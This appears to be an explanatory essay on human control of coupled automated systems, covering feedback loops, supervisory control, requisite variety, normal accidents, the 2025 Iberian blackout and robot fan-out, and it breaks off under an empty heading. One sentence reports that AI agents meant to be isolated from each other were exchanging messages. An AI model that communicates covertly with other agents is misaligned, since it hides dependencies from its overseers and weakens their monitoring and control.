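# Human control of coupled automated systems as networks of people and machines grow

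## What it has meant to be in control of automation

Controlling an automated process means bringing it to a goal and keeping it there by comparing what happens with the goal and acting on the difference. Since the Second World War, engineers and psychologists have studied how people do this, usually with a single machine or a single plant and its control-room crew. But much of today's automation, including that used in air traffic, electricity supply and financial markets, consists of large numbers of subsystems, automated parts that each perform a task using their own feedback loop. Often a change in one subsystem changes what happens in another, which engineers call coupling. The people and subsystems whose actions affect one another form a network, and a large network has far too many subsystems for anyone to steer them one at a time.

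In *Hollnagel's test*, Woods and Branlat (2010) ask what it means for people to be in control of coupled automated systems, a question they took from the psychologist Erik Hollnagel. Their answer revises several older ideas, the most basic of which is the feedback loop.

### The feedback loop

A thermostat on a laboratory water bath shows how a feedback loop works. Somebody sets a goal, such as a temperature between 36 and 37°C. A thermometer measures the water's temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the goal and switches on the heater if the water is too cold. The heater warms the water, and the thermometer takes another reading, which closes the loop. A heater on a ten-minute timer has no feedback loop because it runs for ten minutes whatever the temperature of the water.

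Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, used a thermostatically controlled water bath as an example of a regulator, which is anything that acts to keep a quantity within limits despite disturbances. Somebody may pour in cold water, put a cold object in the bath or let in a draught. The thermostat acts only on the temperature error, so it does not need information about which of these happened. An autopilot similarly regulates an aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll against gusts and passengers walking about. A regulator can also be a person, such as a cyclist controlling the angle of the bicycle. Hollnagel and Lind defined the control problem in the same way whether a human, a computer or the two together make the decisions. In their definition, a process has inputs that the decision-maker can manipulate and outputs that give information about its state.

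Ashby also described how a buyer might choose between two water baths. The buyer tests each for a day against similar disturbances and then compares the temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record gives no clue to what the disturbances were. That same property makes a machine harder to oversee. A person who watches only the temperature cannot tell a day with few disturbances from one on which the heater has run at full power and has no spare capacity for the next draught.

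### From operating to supervising

Until 1788, operators regulated the flow of steam into James Watt's engines by hand. Watt then introduced the centrifugal governor, a mechanical device whose spinning weights swing outwards as the engine speeds up, closing the steam valve. Hollnagel (2024) uses it in *Staying in Nested Loops* to illustrate how simple a regulator can be. The governor took over the inner loop of adjusting the steam, while the operator still controlled an outer loop, deciding how fast the engine should run and whether it should run at all.

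Computers made supervisory control common. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes three waves in the history of control design. Designers first concentrated on fitting displays and controls to human eyes, ears and hands. They then turned to manual control as a whole loop, in which nobody can analyse the person apart from the machine. Supervisory control came in the third wave, with computers that could close the loop themselves. A person sets the initial conditions, receives information and makes occasional adjustments, while a computer does the moment-to-moment work through its own sensors and effectors. The name comes from the supervision of staff, in which a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn these into detailed actions and summarise the results for the supervisor.

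The simplest case in the report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reopen the closing doors. Most supervisors have more to do, and Sheridan divided their work into five roles. Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. Teaching, which the 1984 report lists as "instructing", means putting the plan into the computer. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and adjusting its set points, the target values its control loops maintain. Intervening means interrupting the control loop and acting by hand when something goes wrong or a task has to change. Learning means using this experience to plan better next time.

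These roles form their own loops, which run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjustment alternate with little or no delay, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and what a supervisor learns changes the plans only over a long period. People and machines also divide the roles differently between systems. In a nuclear power plant of the early 1980s, electronic safeguards responded to extreme abnormalities, while the operators took the follow-up actions and managed the less threatening failures alone.

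Sheridan and Hennessy suggested that one person with one computer might supervise many low-level controllers, and they considered this fanning out a proven principle of organisation in physical and biological systems. But they warned that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening at once, and that complexity grows with the number of levels and subsystems, the time a command takes to arrive, and the coupling among subsystems. They conjectured that the wider the span of control and the more far-reaching its effects, the more likely an inappropriate action is to cause a complete loss of control, unless subordinates interpret global commands to suit local conditions. These were the judgements of nine specialists after a two-day workshop and were not based on experiments. Still, it is hard to dispute the workshop's most general claim, that control depends on being able to predict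 what an action will do, whether a person or an automatic controller starts it.

### People and machines as one system

When an autopilot holds an aircraft's height while the crew deal with an engine fault, each controls something and neither controls the flight alone, so it is unhelpful to ask which of them is in control. Hollnagel and Woods proposed asking about the two together, and the field of cognitive systems engineering grew from this proposal. In an introduction to the field, Hollnagel defines a cognitive system as one that can control what it does. A joint cognitive system is two or more systems considered together, at least one of which is a cognitive system. Examples include an airline and a pilot with an autopilot.

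The definition depends on what the system does, whatever it consists of, and this changes what an analyst looks for. An analyst studying the interaction between pilot and instrument panel will ask whether the display is legible and whether the pilot pressed the right key, while one studying the joint system will ask whether the aircraft stayed on its path and, if it did not, how people and equipment that each worked as intended could together cause it to deviate. The joint view is most useful where the parts depend heavily on one another. However, finding that the joint system was in control does not establish whether any person in it could have changed the outcome or knew what was going on.

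### Requisite variety

Ashby showed that there is a limit to what a regulator can achieve, whether it is a person, a machine or both. He presented it as a game played on a table of letters. Player D, for disturbance, picks a row. Player R, for regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wants an *a*.

| D's disturbance | R responds with α | R responds with β | R responds with γ |
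|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | **a** | c |
| 2 | **a** | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | **a** |

R can win every time by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, R can get only *b* or *c* against disturbance 3. Two responses are not enough here to win against all three disturbances.

The general rule covers any table in which no column contains the same outcome twice. Each outcome can then occur for at most as many disturbances as R has responses. With nine disturbances and three responses, there must be at least three different outcomes. Ashby named this the law of requisite variety, meaning that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as the disturbances require. If one response works equally well against several disturbances, the condition on the columns fails and fewer responses can be enough. A reference page titled *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the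 law as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. Here V(E) is the variety that remains in the outcome, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances and V(R) is the variety of the responses, all on a logarithmic scale, so that Ashby's division becomes subtraction. K is buffering, or passive protection such as insulation around the water bath, which absorbs disturbances before anyone has to respond.

In Hollnagel's everyday terms, the law means that a regulator loses control when something happens that it cannot recognise or respond to. Watt's governor avoided this problem because a steam engine can do only a limited number of things, whereas today's combinations of people and technology can do, and have happen to them, many more.

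A simple example shows how coupling makes control harder. If ten subsystems are each open to three disturbances and do not affect one another, ten local loops with three responses apiece can cope, and a supervisor need do nothing. If the right response in each subsystem instead depends on what has hit the other nine, there are three to the tenth power, or 59,049, combinations of disturbances to tell apart. The ten loops still have enough responses, since three responses in each of ten places also make 59,049 combinations. But each loop measures only its own subsystem, so it lacks the information to choose the right response. In Ashby's game, the regulator R always sees the disturbance D's move before replying, and coupling takes this advantage away. Real networks fall somewhere between the two extremes.

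### Hollnagel's two questions

Woods and Branlat report that Hollnagel tests a new technology by asking what it means to be in control and how people can amplify control. In his view, the answers lie in properties of the whole system rather than in the technology itself, and designers can support or neglect those properties.

*Cognitive systems* (Bade, 2008), a review of two books by Hollnagel and Woods, quotes their distinction between using a tool as an amplifier and using it as an interpreter. As an amplifier, the tool extends what the operator can do, and its variety adds to the operator's own. As an interpreter, it handles all communication between the operator and the process, so the operator knows the process only as the screen presents it. Hollnagel and Woods warned that this knowledge may be shallow, and that people are more likely to use a computer as an interpreter the more sophisticated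 it is. This is a difficulty for large networks, which nobody can perceive without a computer's help.

Woods and Branlat ask what it means to be in control, and how to amplify control, in systems where networking, sensing and automation have spread together. These technologies let people gather information, work across roles and exert control over a wider range. They write that the same technologies have also made processes so interdependent that "coupling has run amok" and supervisory control no longer fits. Being in control of such a system requires being able to navigate its interdependencies. Amplifying control therefore requires tools that reveal and track the interdependencies that matter, and that help people anticipate how the effects of a possible action will spread through the network and bear on their goals.

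When an airport has to close a runway, for example, a conventional display shows the closure and the queue that builds up behind it. The tool that Woods and Branlat have in mind would project the later effects, such as crews running out of permitted hours and aircraft missing elsewhere the next morning, and would show which of them threaten the goals of the airport or the airlines. Relating the effects to goals matters because a map of every dependency would overwhelm the people reading it. According to Bade, Hollnagel and Woods counted the belief that more data automatically leads to better decisions among the most unfortunate mistakes of the information society.

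Before 2010, Sheridan and Hennessy had already listed coupling as a source of complexity and treated prediction as fundamental to control. But they pictured the system as a hierarchy in which control passes one way between levels, with goals coming down from the top and resources and limitations coming up from below. In a dense network, many effects also run sideways from one subsystem to another, and the supervisor may have commanded none of them. A supervisor can therefore perform all five of Sheridan's roles well for each individual subsystem and still miss how the subsystems affect each other.

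Woods and Branlat conclude that supervisory control is giving way to polycentric control, in which several centres with real authority adjust to one another. This conclusion goes beyond the rest of their argument, because better projections could help a single supervisor as much as they help many. The case for several centres also requires that no single centre can take in the projections or act on them in time, which will depend on the network.

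### Steering, understanding and answering for the outcome

*Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) begins its history of human control with wooden throwing spears about 300,000 years old. The thrower chose the target, could roughly predict the spear's flight, and was responsible for where it landed. People still use the word "control" for all three. In a network, one person no longer has all three, so a claim that people are in control may be true of one and false of another.

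Steering is the ability to change the outcome. It comes in degrees, and people may be able to steer part of a network but not the whole. On 6 May 2010, a large number of automated trading programs around the world helped cause a sudden stock market crash. Flemisch and colleagues treat it as a case of lost control, because the programs ran at a speed and scale that people could no longer manage. A firm that could switch off its own program could steer that program but not the market.

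Understanding means knowing what is happening and what is likely to follow. A trader who understood the crash within seconds would still have been too slow to stop it. Understanding is worth having even then because, as Sheridan and Hennessy remarked of operators, if trouble is unavoidable one would at least like to be able to predict it. An operator can also steer a system without understanding it. Someone who knows a plant only through its screens may run it well for years, as long as it stays within the situations that the designer of the screens foresaw.

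Answerability means that a person can rightly be called to account for what the system does. Law often ties answerability to steering. For example, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which Flemisch and colleagues cite, requires every driver to be able at all times to control the vehicle or guide the animals. The standard of meaningful human control, which grew out of debates over autonomous weapons, requires a similar tie between people and automated systems. This tie is harder to maintain in large organisations, which Hollnagel describes as nested feedback loops, from the pilot in the cockpit up through supervisors and managers to the government regulator. Information is filtered several times before it reaches the upper loops, and it can take months or years to find out whether a recommendation had its intended effect. The people in those loops set the conditions under which others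 work, and they may have to answer for the results even though they do little of the steering and their understanding is late and second-hand.

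## How coupling spreads the effects of an action

A person who steers one subsystem often disturbs others coupled to it. Suppose the heaters of two of Ashby's water baths draw on the same weak electrical circuit. When the first bath cools, its thermostat switches on its heater. The extra current lowers the voltage on the circuit, so the second heater gives out less heat. The second bath then begins to cool, and its thermostat keeps its heater on for longer. This holds the voltage down, so the disturbance returns to the first bath, which takes longer to warm.

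Neither thermostat is faulty, since each responds to its neighbour's heater as it would to a draught. As with a single bath, the thermometers may read normally until somebody plugs in a third bath and none of the heaters can keep up.

### When every controller corrects at once

A small calculation shows why the number of subsystems matters. Suppose there are *n* subsystems, and the output of each equals its own input plus *k* times the sum of the other inputs, where *k* is the strength of the coupling. Each subsystem has a controller that compares the subsystem's output with a target and changes the subsystem's input by the full amount of the error.

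Now let every output be one unit too high. All the controllers read their outputs at the same moment, and each lowers its own input by one unit. That would be exactly right if nothing else changed. But the other *n* − 1 inputs have also fallen by one unit, and each of them takes a further *k* off the output. Every output therefore ends up *k*(*n* − 1) below its target. In the next round all the controllers raise their inputs, and the outputs overshoot the other way. An error common to all the subsystems changes sign in every round and is *k*(*n* − 1) times its previous size. With *k* = 0.1 and a starting error of 1, the results are:

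| Number of subsystems | Multiplier per round | Size of the error after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 2.59 |

The system settles with ten subsystems but not with twelve, even though each controller works correctly in both cases. An engineer who tested the twelve controllers separately would pass them all. The worst case is an error shared by all the outputs. If some outputs are too high and others too low, so that the errors sum to zero, each error shrinks to a tenth of its size every round.

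The subsystems behave better if they take turns, each reading its output after the previous one has acted. They then settle for any *k* from 0 up to (but not including) 1, however many there are. With twelve subsystems and *k* = 0.1, the largest error after one full round is 0.62, compared with 1.1 when they all correct together. However, each subsystem must wait for the other eleven to act before it can correct again. If new disturbances arrive faster than the turns come round, taking turns helps little.

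This is an illustration, not a model of a real network. It leaves out limits on how far an input can move, protective devices that disconnect equipment, and the tendency of most subsystems to affect a few neighbours strongly and the rest hardly at all. It also leaves out an obvious remedy, correcting less. If each of the twelve controllers removes only half of its error at a time, the common error shrinks to a twentieth of its size in every round. But the safe amount depends on *k* and *n*. With a hundred subsystems, each controller would have to remove less than about 18% of its error at a time. Nobody can work out that limit from measurements of one subsystem, so somebody has to know about the network and find out when it grows.

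### How delay limits correction

The twelve controllers fail partly because they act on old readings. Any feedback loop has a delay, which is the time needed to measure a disturbance, choose a response and carry it out. If the delay is *T* seconds, a sudden disturbance goes uncorrected for *T* seconds, however strong the eventual response. If a disturbance grows steadily, the correction lags behind it by the rate of growth multiplied by *T*.

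Disturbances that swing up and down are harder to correct. Suppose a controller cancels exactly the disturbance it measured, but *T* seconds late. If each full swing takes *P* seconds, the remaining error is 2 sin(π*T*/*P*) times the size of the original disturbance. As *T* increases from zero, the correction helps only until *T* reaches a sixth of *P*. With a longer delay it increases the error, doubling it when *T* is half of *P*, because the correction then pushes in the same direction as the disturbance. A controller that can predict the next swing avoids this limit.

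Electricity grids sometimes oscillate at 0.2 hertz, or one swing every five seconds. A controller countering each swing without prediction would need a delay of less than about 0.8 seconds, or less than 0.27 seconds if the oscillation were at 0.63 hertz. Control-room operators cannot work at that speed, so they change the grid itself, for instance by connecting more lines, so that the oscillation dies away without further action. This can work well, but it also changes everything else that depends on those lines.

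### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, described systems in which effects spread too quickly and unpredictably for operators to follow. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He used "tight coupling" to mean a lack of slack. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, and people can fall back only on the buffers and substitutes that designers provided in advance. This is narrower than coupling in general, since two subsystems that strongly affect each other may still be loosely coupled in Perrow's sense if people have a day to respond.

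Perrow used the term "interactive complexity" to mean that parts can affect one another in sequences that operators did not expect and either cannot see or cannot immediately understand. He contrasted this with the linear interactions of an assembly line, where a stoppage at one station plainly holds up the next. Complexity allows several small failures to combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves no time to intervene. He concluded that systems with both properties will sooner or later have serious accidents, whatever their operators do. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

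The main objection came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. They studied naval aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seemed to have both of Perrow's properties yet had remarkably few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of letting whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. This suggests that the way people organise their work can overcome the risks created by the technology's structure.

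Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that a good safety record can be the result of luck. He examined the American nuclear weapons system, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, and found a series of close calls. In October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey falsely reported a missile launched from Cuba. The crew had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan also found that extra safeguards could create unexpected interactions.

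Sagan's reply weakens the objection but doesn't prove Perrow right, because a close call that people caught in time is evidence of both danger and recovery. Perrow gave no scale for either of his properties and no expected rate of accidents, so it is hard to say what record would count against him. His two concepts are more useful for asking how the parts of a particular system can affect each other and how long anyone would have to respond. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled systems with fairly linear interactions. A blackout in 2025 suggests he underrated their complexity.

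### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting power to more than 50 million people. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel found no single root cause. In ENTSO-E's briefing on the report, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel described the blackout as the most severe on the European system in over 20 years and the first due to overvoltage.

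The voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the lines without doing any net work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines also supply reactive power. In Spain, operators could counter high voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to switch these by hand. Conventional power stations had to follow reference values for reactive power. Wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced, regardless of the voltage.

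The trouble began with two oscillations, the first between 12:03 and 12:08 at 0.63 hertz and the second between 12:19 and 12:22 at 0.2 hertz, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report. Spanish and French operators followed their agreed protocol for such cases. They connected more lines, reduced the flow from Spain to France and fixed the power on the direct-current link between the two countries, according to the panel's earlier slides in ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). The oscillations died away, but the voltage rose because the same power, or less, now flowed over more lines and each line carried a lighter load. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that the operators switched 11 lines, which improved the damping but worsened the overvoltage.

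The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32, about 58% of the country's shunt-reactor capacity was connected. The rest of the sequence took less than a minute and a half:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW and so absorb less reactive power; voltages rise |
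| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
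| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

Each disconnection helped to cause the next. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reports that the transformer near Granada was carrying 355 MW into the grid and absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power just before it tripped. When it tripped, the grid lost both the power and the absorption, and the voltage rose further. Overvoltage protection then disconnected other plants, which had also been absorbing reactive power. A relay that disconnects a generator protects it from damage but exposes the remaining generators to a higher voltage. No generator in Portugal disconnected until 12:33:18, yet the whole country lost power seconds later.

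High voltage also tripped small rooftop solar systems, so those houses drew more electricity from the grid. Higher voltage increased consumption directly as well. The panel found that the resulting change in flows reduced the load on some transmission lines, which raised the voltage again.

The controllers in the calculation all worked as intended, but some devices in the actual disturbance did not. Some plants disconnected at voltages that the rules required them to withstand, and some did so instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Several large conventional generators met their reference value for reactive power less than 75% of the time. With correct settings and better compliance, the coupling would have remained, but fewer plants would have passed the disturbance on.

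#### What the operators could see

At 12:32 the control room had little cause for alarm. The oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts (kV), while Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV on the 400 kV grid. When the transformer near Granada tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, which was within even the stricter range of 380 to 420 kV used elsewhere in Europe. The limits on grid voltage were therefore a poor guide to when connected equipment would trip.

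The remaining ability to absorb reactive power mattered more, and the operators could not see it well. They had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026). Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, stated that it had planned the day on the assumption that all generators would meet their obligations. Yet the panel found that such gaps had occurred in Spain before, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). Rooftop systems were also largely invisible to operators, and even the companies that run the local distribution grids had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW.

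The investigators also had difficulty reconstructing the event. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warnings that some owners had no fault records and that many clocks were too inaccurate to establish the exact order of events. The sequence of large trips is well supported, but the cause of some smaller ones remains unknown. These include a loss of 208 MW from small wind and solar units shortly before the first large trip.

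#### What they could still have done

By the last 38 seconds, the operators could do nothing useful by hand. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) cites the panel's conclusion that only dynamic voltage control, equipment that responds automatically and continuously, could have limited the voltage at that stage. Unused shunt reactors were available, but deciding on the switching and carrying it out took too long. Automatic load shedding began on time but did not help, because it is designed to disconnect customers when a shortage of generation pulls down the frequency. This collapse came from excess voltage, and disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines still further. Heavier rotating machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have saved the system either. In the panel's simulations, the two countries lost synchronism even with much more of it.

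The operators had more choice between 12:22, when the second oscillation ended, and 12:32. They asked for another power station to help regulate the voltage, but it could not start before the collapse, according to the Spanish government's findings in Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. They could also have connected more shunt reactors. This would probably have helped, since the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But it is easier to recommend in hindsight, because the voltage was within limits at the time and had recently been low enough for operators to take reactors out.

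The best opportunities came even earlier. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, but after security assessments on the morning of the 28th decided that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Years earlier, the rules could have required wind and solar plants to respond to voltage, which they are technically able to do. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that Red Eléctrica had identified this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. The process of changing the rules also has a delay, in this case far longer than the 22 seconds between the first large trip and the loss of synchronism.

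The companies involved still disagree about who should have acted. In June 2026 the president of the Spanish utilities' association blamed Red Eléctrica for running the system with too little conventional generation and ignoring earlier warnings (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026). Red Eléctrica replied to the final report by insisting that it "did not fail". Both have an interest in the answer, and the panel had no mandate to assign liability.

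Like the accidents Perrow describes, the blackout happened quickly, and fixing one problem created the conditions for another. It does not fit his claim that such accidents are inevitable. UKERC considers the conditions difficult but neither unexpected nor unmanageable. Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* quotes Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, as saying of voltage control that "it's something we've been able to do for decades". The panel wants automatic switching of shunt reactors, a live display of reactive reserves, and wind and solar plants that respond to voltage. These measures address the delay and the missing information, but they also add many fast controllers that affect one another, and engineers will have to tune them together. Converters, the electronic devices that connect solar plants and many wind turbines to the grid, had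 already driven the 0.63 hertz oscillation that began the day's trouble.

### Finding out what depends on what

*The Race between Protection and Control* proposes an example of the tools that Woods and Branlat ask for, a calculation for the grid. It starts from the premise that operators cannot see from existing control-room tools how much fast voltage control they need. The method calculates how much reactive reserve would prevent a cascade of overvoltage trips, where the reserve must be, and how quickly it must respond. In simulations of four systems, one of which reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it gave usable estimates of the reserve. Nobody has yet shown what operators would do with the method under pressure. It also needs accurate data on protective relays, and in Spain many of the actual settings differed from the rules. An error in a relay's voltage reading increases the reserve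 required.

An operator's map of dependencies can also omit a connection. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents supposedly isolated from one another had been exchanging messages.

Software engineers meet this problem often, because large internet services change every day and rely on programs from many suppliers. The *STELLA* report (2017), edited by Woods, describes three failures in such services that engineers and researchers compared at a meeting that March. In all three, components had interacted in ways that the engineers had not anticipated. The weaknesses had been present for weeks or months before minor events or nearly normal conditions triggered the failures. The participants called such hidden weaknesses dark debt. Programmers cannot list dark debt for later repair, as they can with shortcuts they take knowingly, because it consists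 of interactions that nobody has noticed.

The report also describes how the engineers worked out what was happening. They could not observe the running software directly, so each had built up a partial and somewhat outdated picture of the system from screens, logs and the results of commands. During a failure they gathered in online chat channels, posted what they found, proposed explanations and tested them. One engineer's knowledge of a database might explain what another had seen on a web server. Some failures also damaged the tools for diagnosis or repair, because those tools depended on the part that had broken. The participants called these circular dependencies "strange loops".

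Three cases chosen by the organisations that experienced them cannot show how common such failures are, but they do show that the people involved learned about important dependencies only when something went wrong. The report therefore advises engineers to study an incident for what it reveals about the system, as well as for a fault to repair, and to share what they learn with colleagues whose understanding of the system is also out of date. This improves their understanding for the next incident, but it is slow and would not have helped the Spanish operators at 12:32.

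NASA's mission control for the space shuttle had a quicker way to pass on knowledge of dependencies. Each controller was responsible for one of the shuttle's systems, such as the mechanical or electrical system, and had support from specialists in back rooms. They talked over voice loops, shared audio channels that each carried the conversation of a particular group. One loop connected the controllers with the flight director, another carried the exchanges with the crew, and others linked the controllers with their back rooms. Controllers listened to several loops at once, with the most relevant ones louder, and strict rules governed who could speak on each.

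*Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (1999), by Emily Patterson, Jennifer Watts-Perotti and Woods, describes how controllers used the loops. In one case a hydraulic leak developed while a shuttle was climbing into orbit. The other controllers overheard the mechanical systems controller report it to the flight director, and they began working out what the leak would mean for their own systems before anyone asked. Because each listener could judge this for their own system, the reporting controller did not need to know who would be affected, and no central map had to contain that information. The loops also let controllers hear when a colleague was busy, so they could hold a question until a quieter moment.

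The study was observational and did not compare missions with and without voice loops, so it cannot measure their benefit. Its explanation of why they worked is plausible but depends on conditions that many networks lack. The controllers had trained together for years, knew each other's systems well enough to recognise what mattered, and followed rules that kept the talk short. A leak also takes longer to develop than a cascade of tripping relays. Most importantly, every controller had to follow several conversations while watching a console, so each added loop left less attention for the rest.

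## How many subsystems one person can attend to

Attention limits how many subsystems one person can supervise, even when every subsystem works properly. Robotics researchers have studied this limit closely because robots stand idle when their operator runs short of attention, and observers can count the idle robots. Fan-out is their term for the number of robots, or other automated units, that one person can keep working at an acceptable level.

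### Fan-out

Suppose a robot can work alone for nine minutes before its performance drops too low (its neglect time, *NT*), and an operator then needs one minute to set it right (its interaction time, *IT*). While the first robot works alone, the operator can spend a minute on each of nine others and return just as the first needs help, so one person can keep ten robots going. In general, the number of robots one person can manage, called fan-out, equals *NT*/*IT* + 1.

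Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive the same result from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up, which is *IT*/(*IT* + *NT*), or a tenth in the example. Fan-out is the inverse of this share. They warn against pursuing a long neglect time for its own sake, because a designer can lengthen it simply by slowing the robot down. A robot instructed in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take up all the time the operator gained.

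Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead divide activity time by interaction time. Activity time runs from the moment a robot receives a command until it stops making progress or receives another, whether or not the operator is watching. A driver can hardly neglect a car at all, even though it is active for almost all of a journey. If the robot in the example keeps working during its minute of interaction, its activity time is ten minutes and the fan-out is again ten. If it stands still during that minute, as a factory robot does during setup, its activity time is nine minutes and the fan-out is nine.

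Olsen and Wood chose activity time after failing to get a usable measure of neglect time. They had placed simulated robots at random in a maze and timed how long each could run, but these times overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone. Operators stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they set short, safe goals for robots they did not trust.

In one test, eight people competed for cash prizes by searching mazes with up to 18 simulated robots. They kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles. With the route-planning robots, the average rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. In another test, tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut the average from 2.5 to 0.9, because faster robots ran into obstacles sooner. Fan-out, the number of robots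 one person can keep active at once, therefore depends on the robots and the task as much as on the person.

### What waiting does to the number

The formula *NT*/*IT* + 1 assumes that no two robots need help at once. But robots need help at irregular times, so some have to wait. Mary Cummings and P. J. Mitchell added a waiting time, *WT*, to the formula, making it *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1. In the example, a two-minute wait reduces the fan-out from ten to 9/3 + 1, or four.

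A two-minute wait is realistic. If ten such robots call at random moments and the interactions vary randomly in length, queueing theory gives a mean wait of almost exactly that. Each robot then works for nine minutes out of every twelve, which may be good enough for a search. In a team of four, the mean wait would be only about 20 seconds, so a wait measured with ten robots overstates the wait for a smaller team. Team size and waiting time therefore have to be worked out together. With these numbers, the solution is about six robots and a wait of about 43 seconds.

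In a very large network, a few waiting units hardly reduce the flow of new requests, and a simpler calculation will do. Suppose requests arrive at random and take one minute each on average, again with random variation. If the load is the share of the person's time that requests take up, the mean wait in minutes is load/(1 − load):

| Load | Mean wait before help begins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute |
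| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 99 minutes |

The wait grows so steeply because a person can work off a backlog only in spare time. At 50% load, ten extra requests take about 20 minutes to clear. At 99% load, the person has only one spare minute in every hundred, so the same ten requests take about 1,000 minutes. If every request took exactly one minute, the mean waits would be half as long but would rise in the same way. If a supervisor seems idle half the time, that spare time may be what keeps waits short.

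Coupling lengthens waits by bunching requests together. Suppose ten robots each need one minute of an operator's time. None waits if they call one minute apart. If one disturbance makes all ten call at once, they wait 4.5 minutes on average and the last waits nine, although the operator's total work is the same.

### Tests with human operators

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested the formulas on 12 people who each directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze. Operators gained a point for every object and lost one for every robot still inside at the end. They did best with between four and six robots. As the number of robots increased, operators less often helped the one that most needed it, according to a computed estimate of the best choice.

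None of the formulas consistently predicted this result. The estimate from *NT*/*IT* + 1 was higher when the measurements came from sessions with more robots, because neglect time also rose. People with two robots fussed over the robots' routes, while people with eight left them alone for longer. The version with waiting time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low. One likely reason is that it counts a robot's whole wait as lost, although the operator may be spending that time on another robot. The formulas are safer for comparing two designs than for deciding how many robots to give an operator.

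People are also poor judges of their own limit. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) analysed a similar study with 16 operators, whose results again peaked at about six robots. An operator with eight could have left two outside the maze, but only three operators held any back. Most sent in too many and spent the last minute trying to get them out. A computer could recommend which robot to help next, but Crandall and colleagues concluded that such advice should guide operators' choices rather than dictate them, because small changes in conditions can make the model behind it badly wrong.

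Even the way a screen shows the queue of robots waiting for help affects how well operators perform. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, describe experiments in which operators searched for disaster victims through the cameras of simulated robots and freed any that got stuck. Operators did better when they saw every waiting robot than when they saw only the first in the queue. This was unexpected, since all the failures took equally long to fix.

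In a second experiment the repairs varied in length, and one display sent operators to the shortest repair first. They made fewer false identifications than with first come, first served. They also seemed to mark victims faster and recover more robots, but these differences fell just short of statistical significance. They missed fewer victims than operators who saw the full list. Taking the shortest job first gets the most robots moving in a given time. In a coupled network, though, the longest repair may be the one holding up everything else.

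### When the units depend on one another

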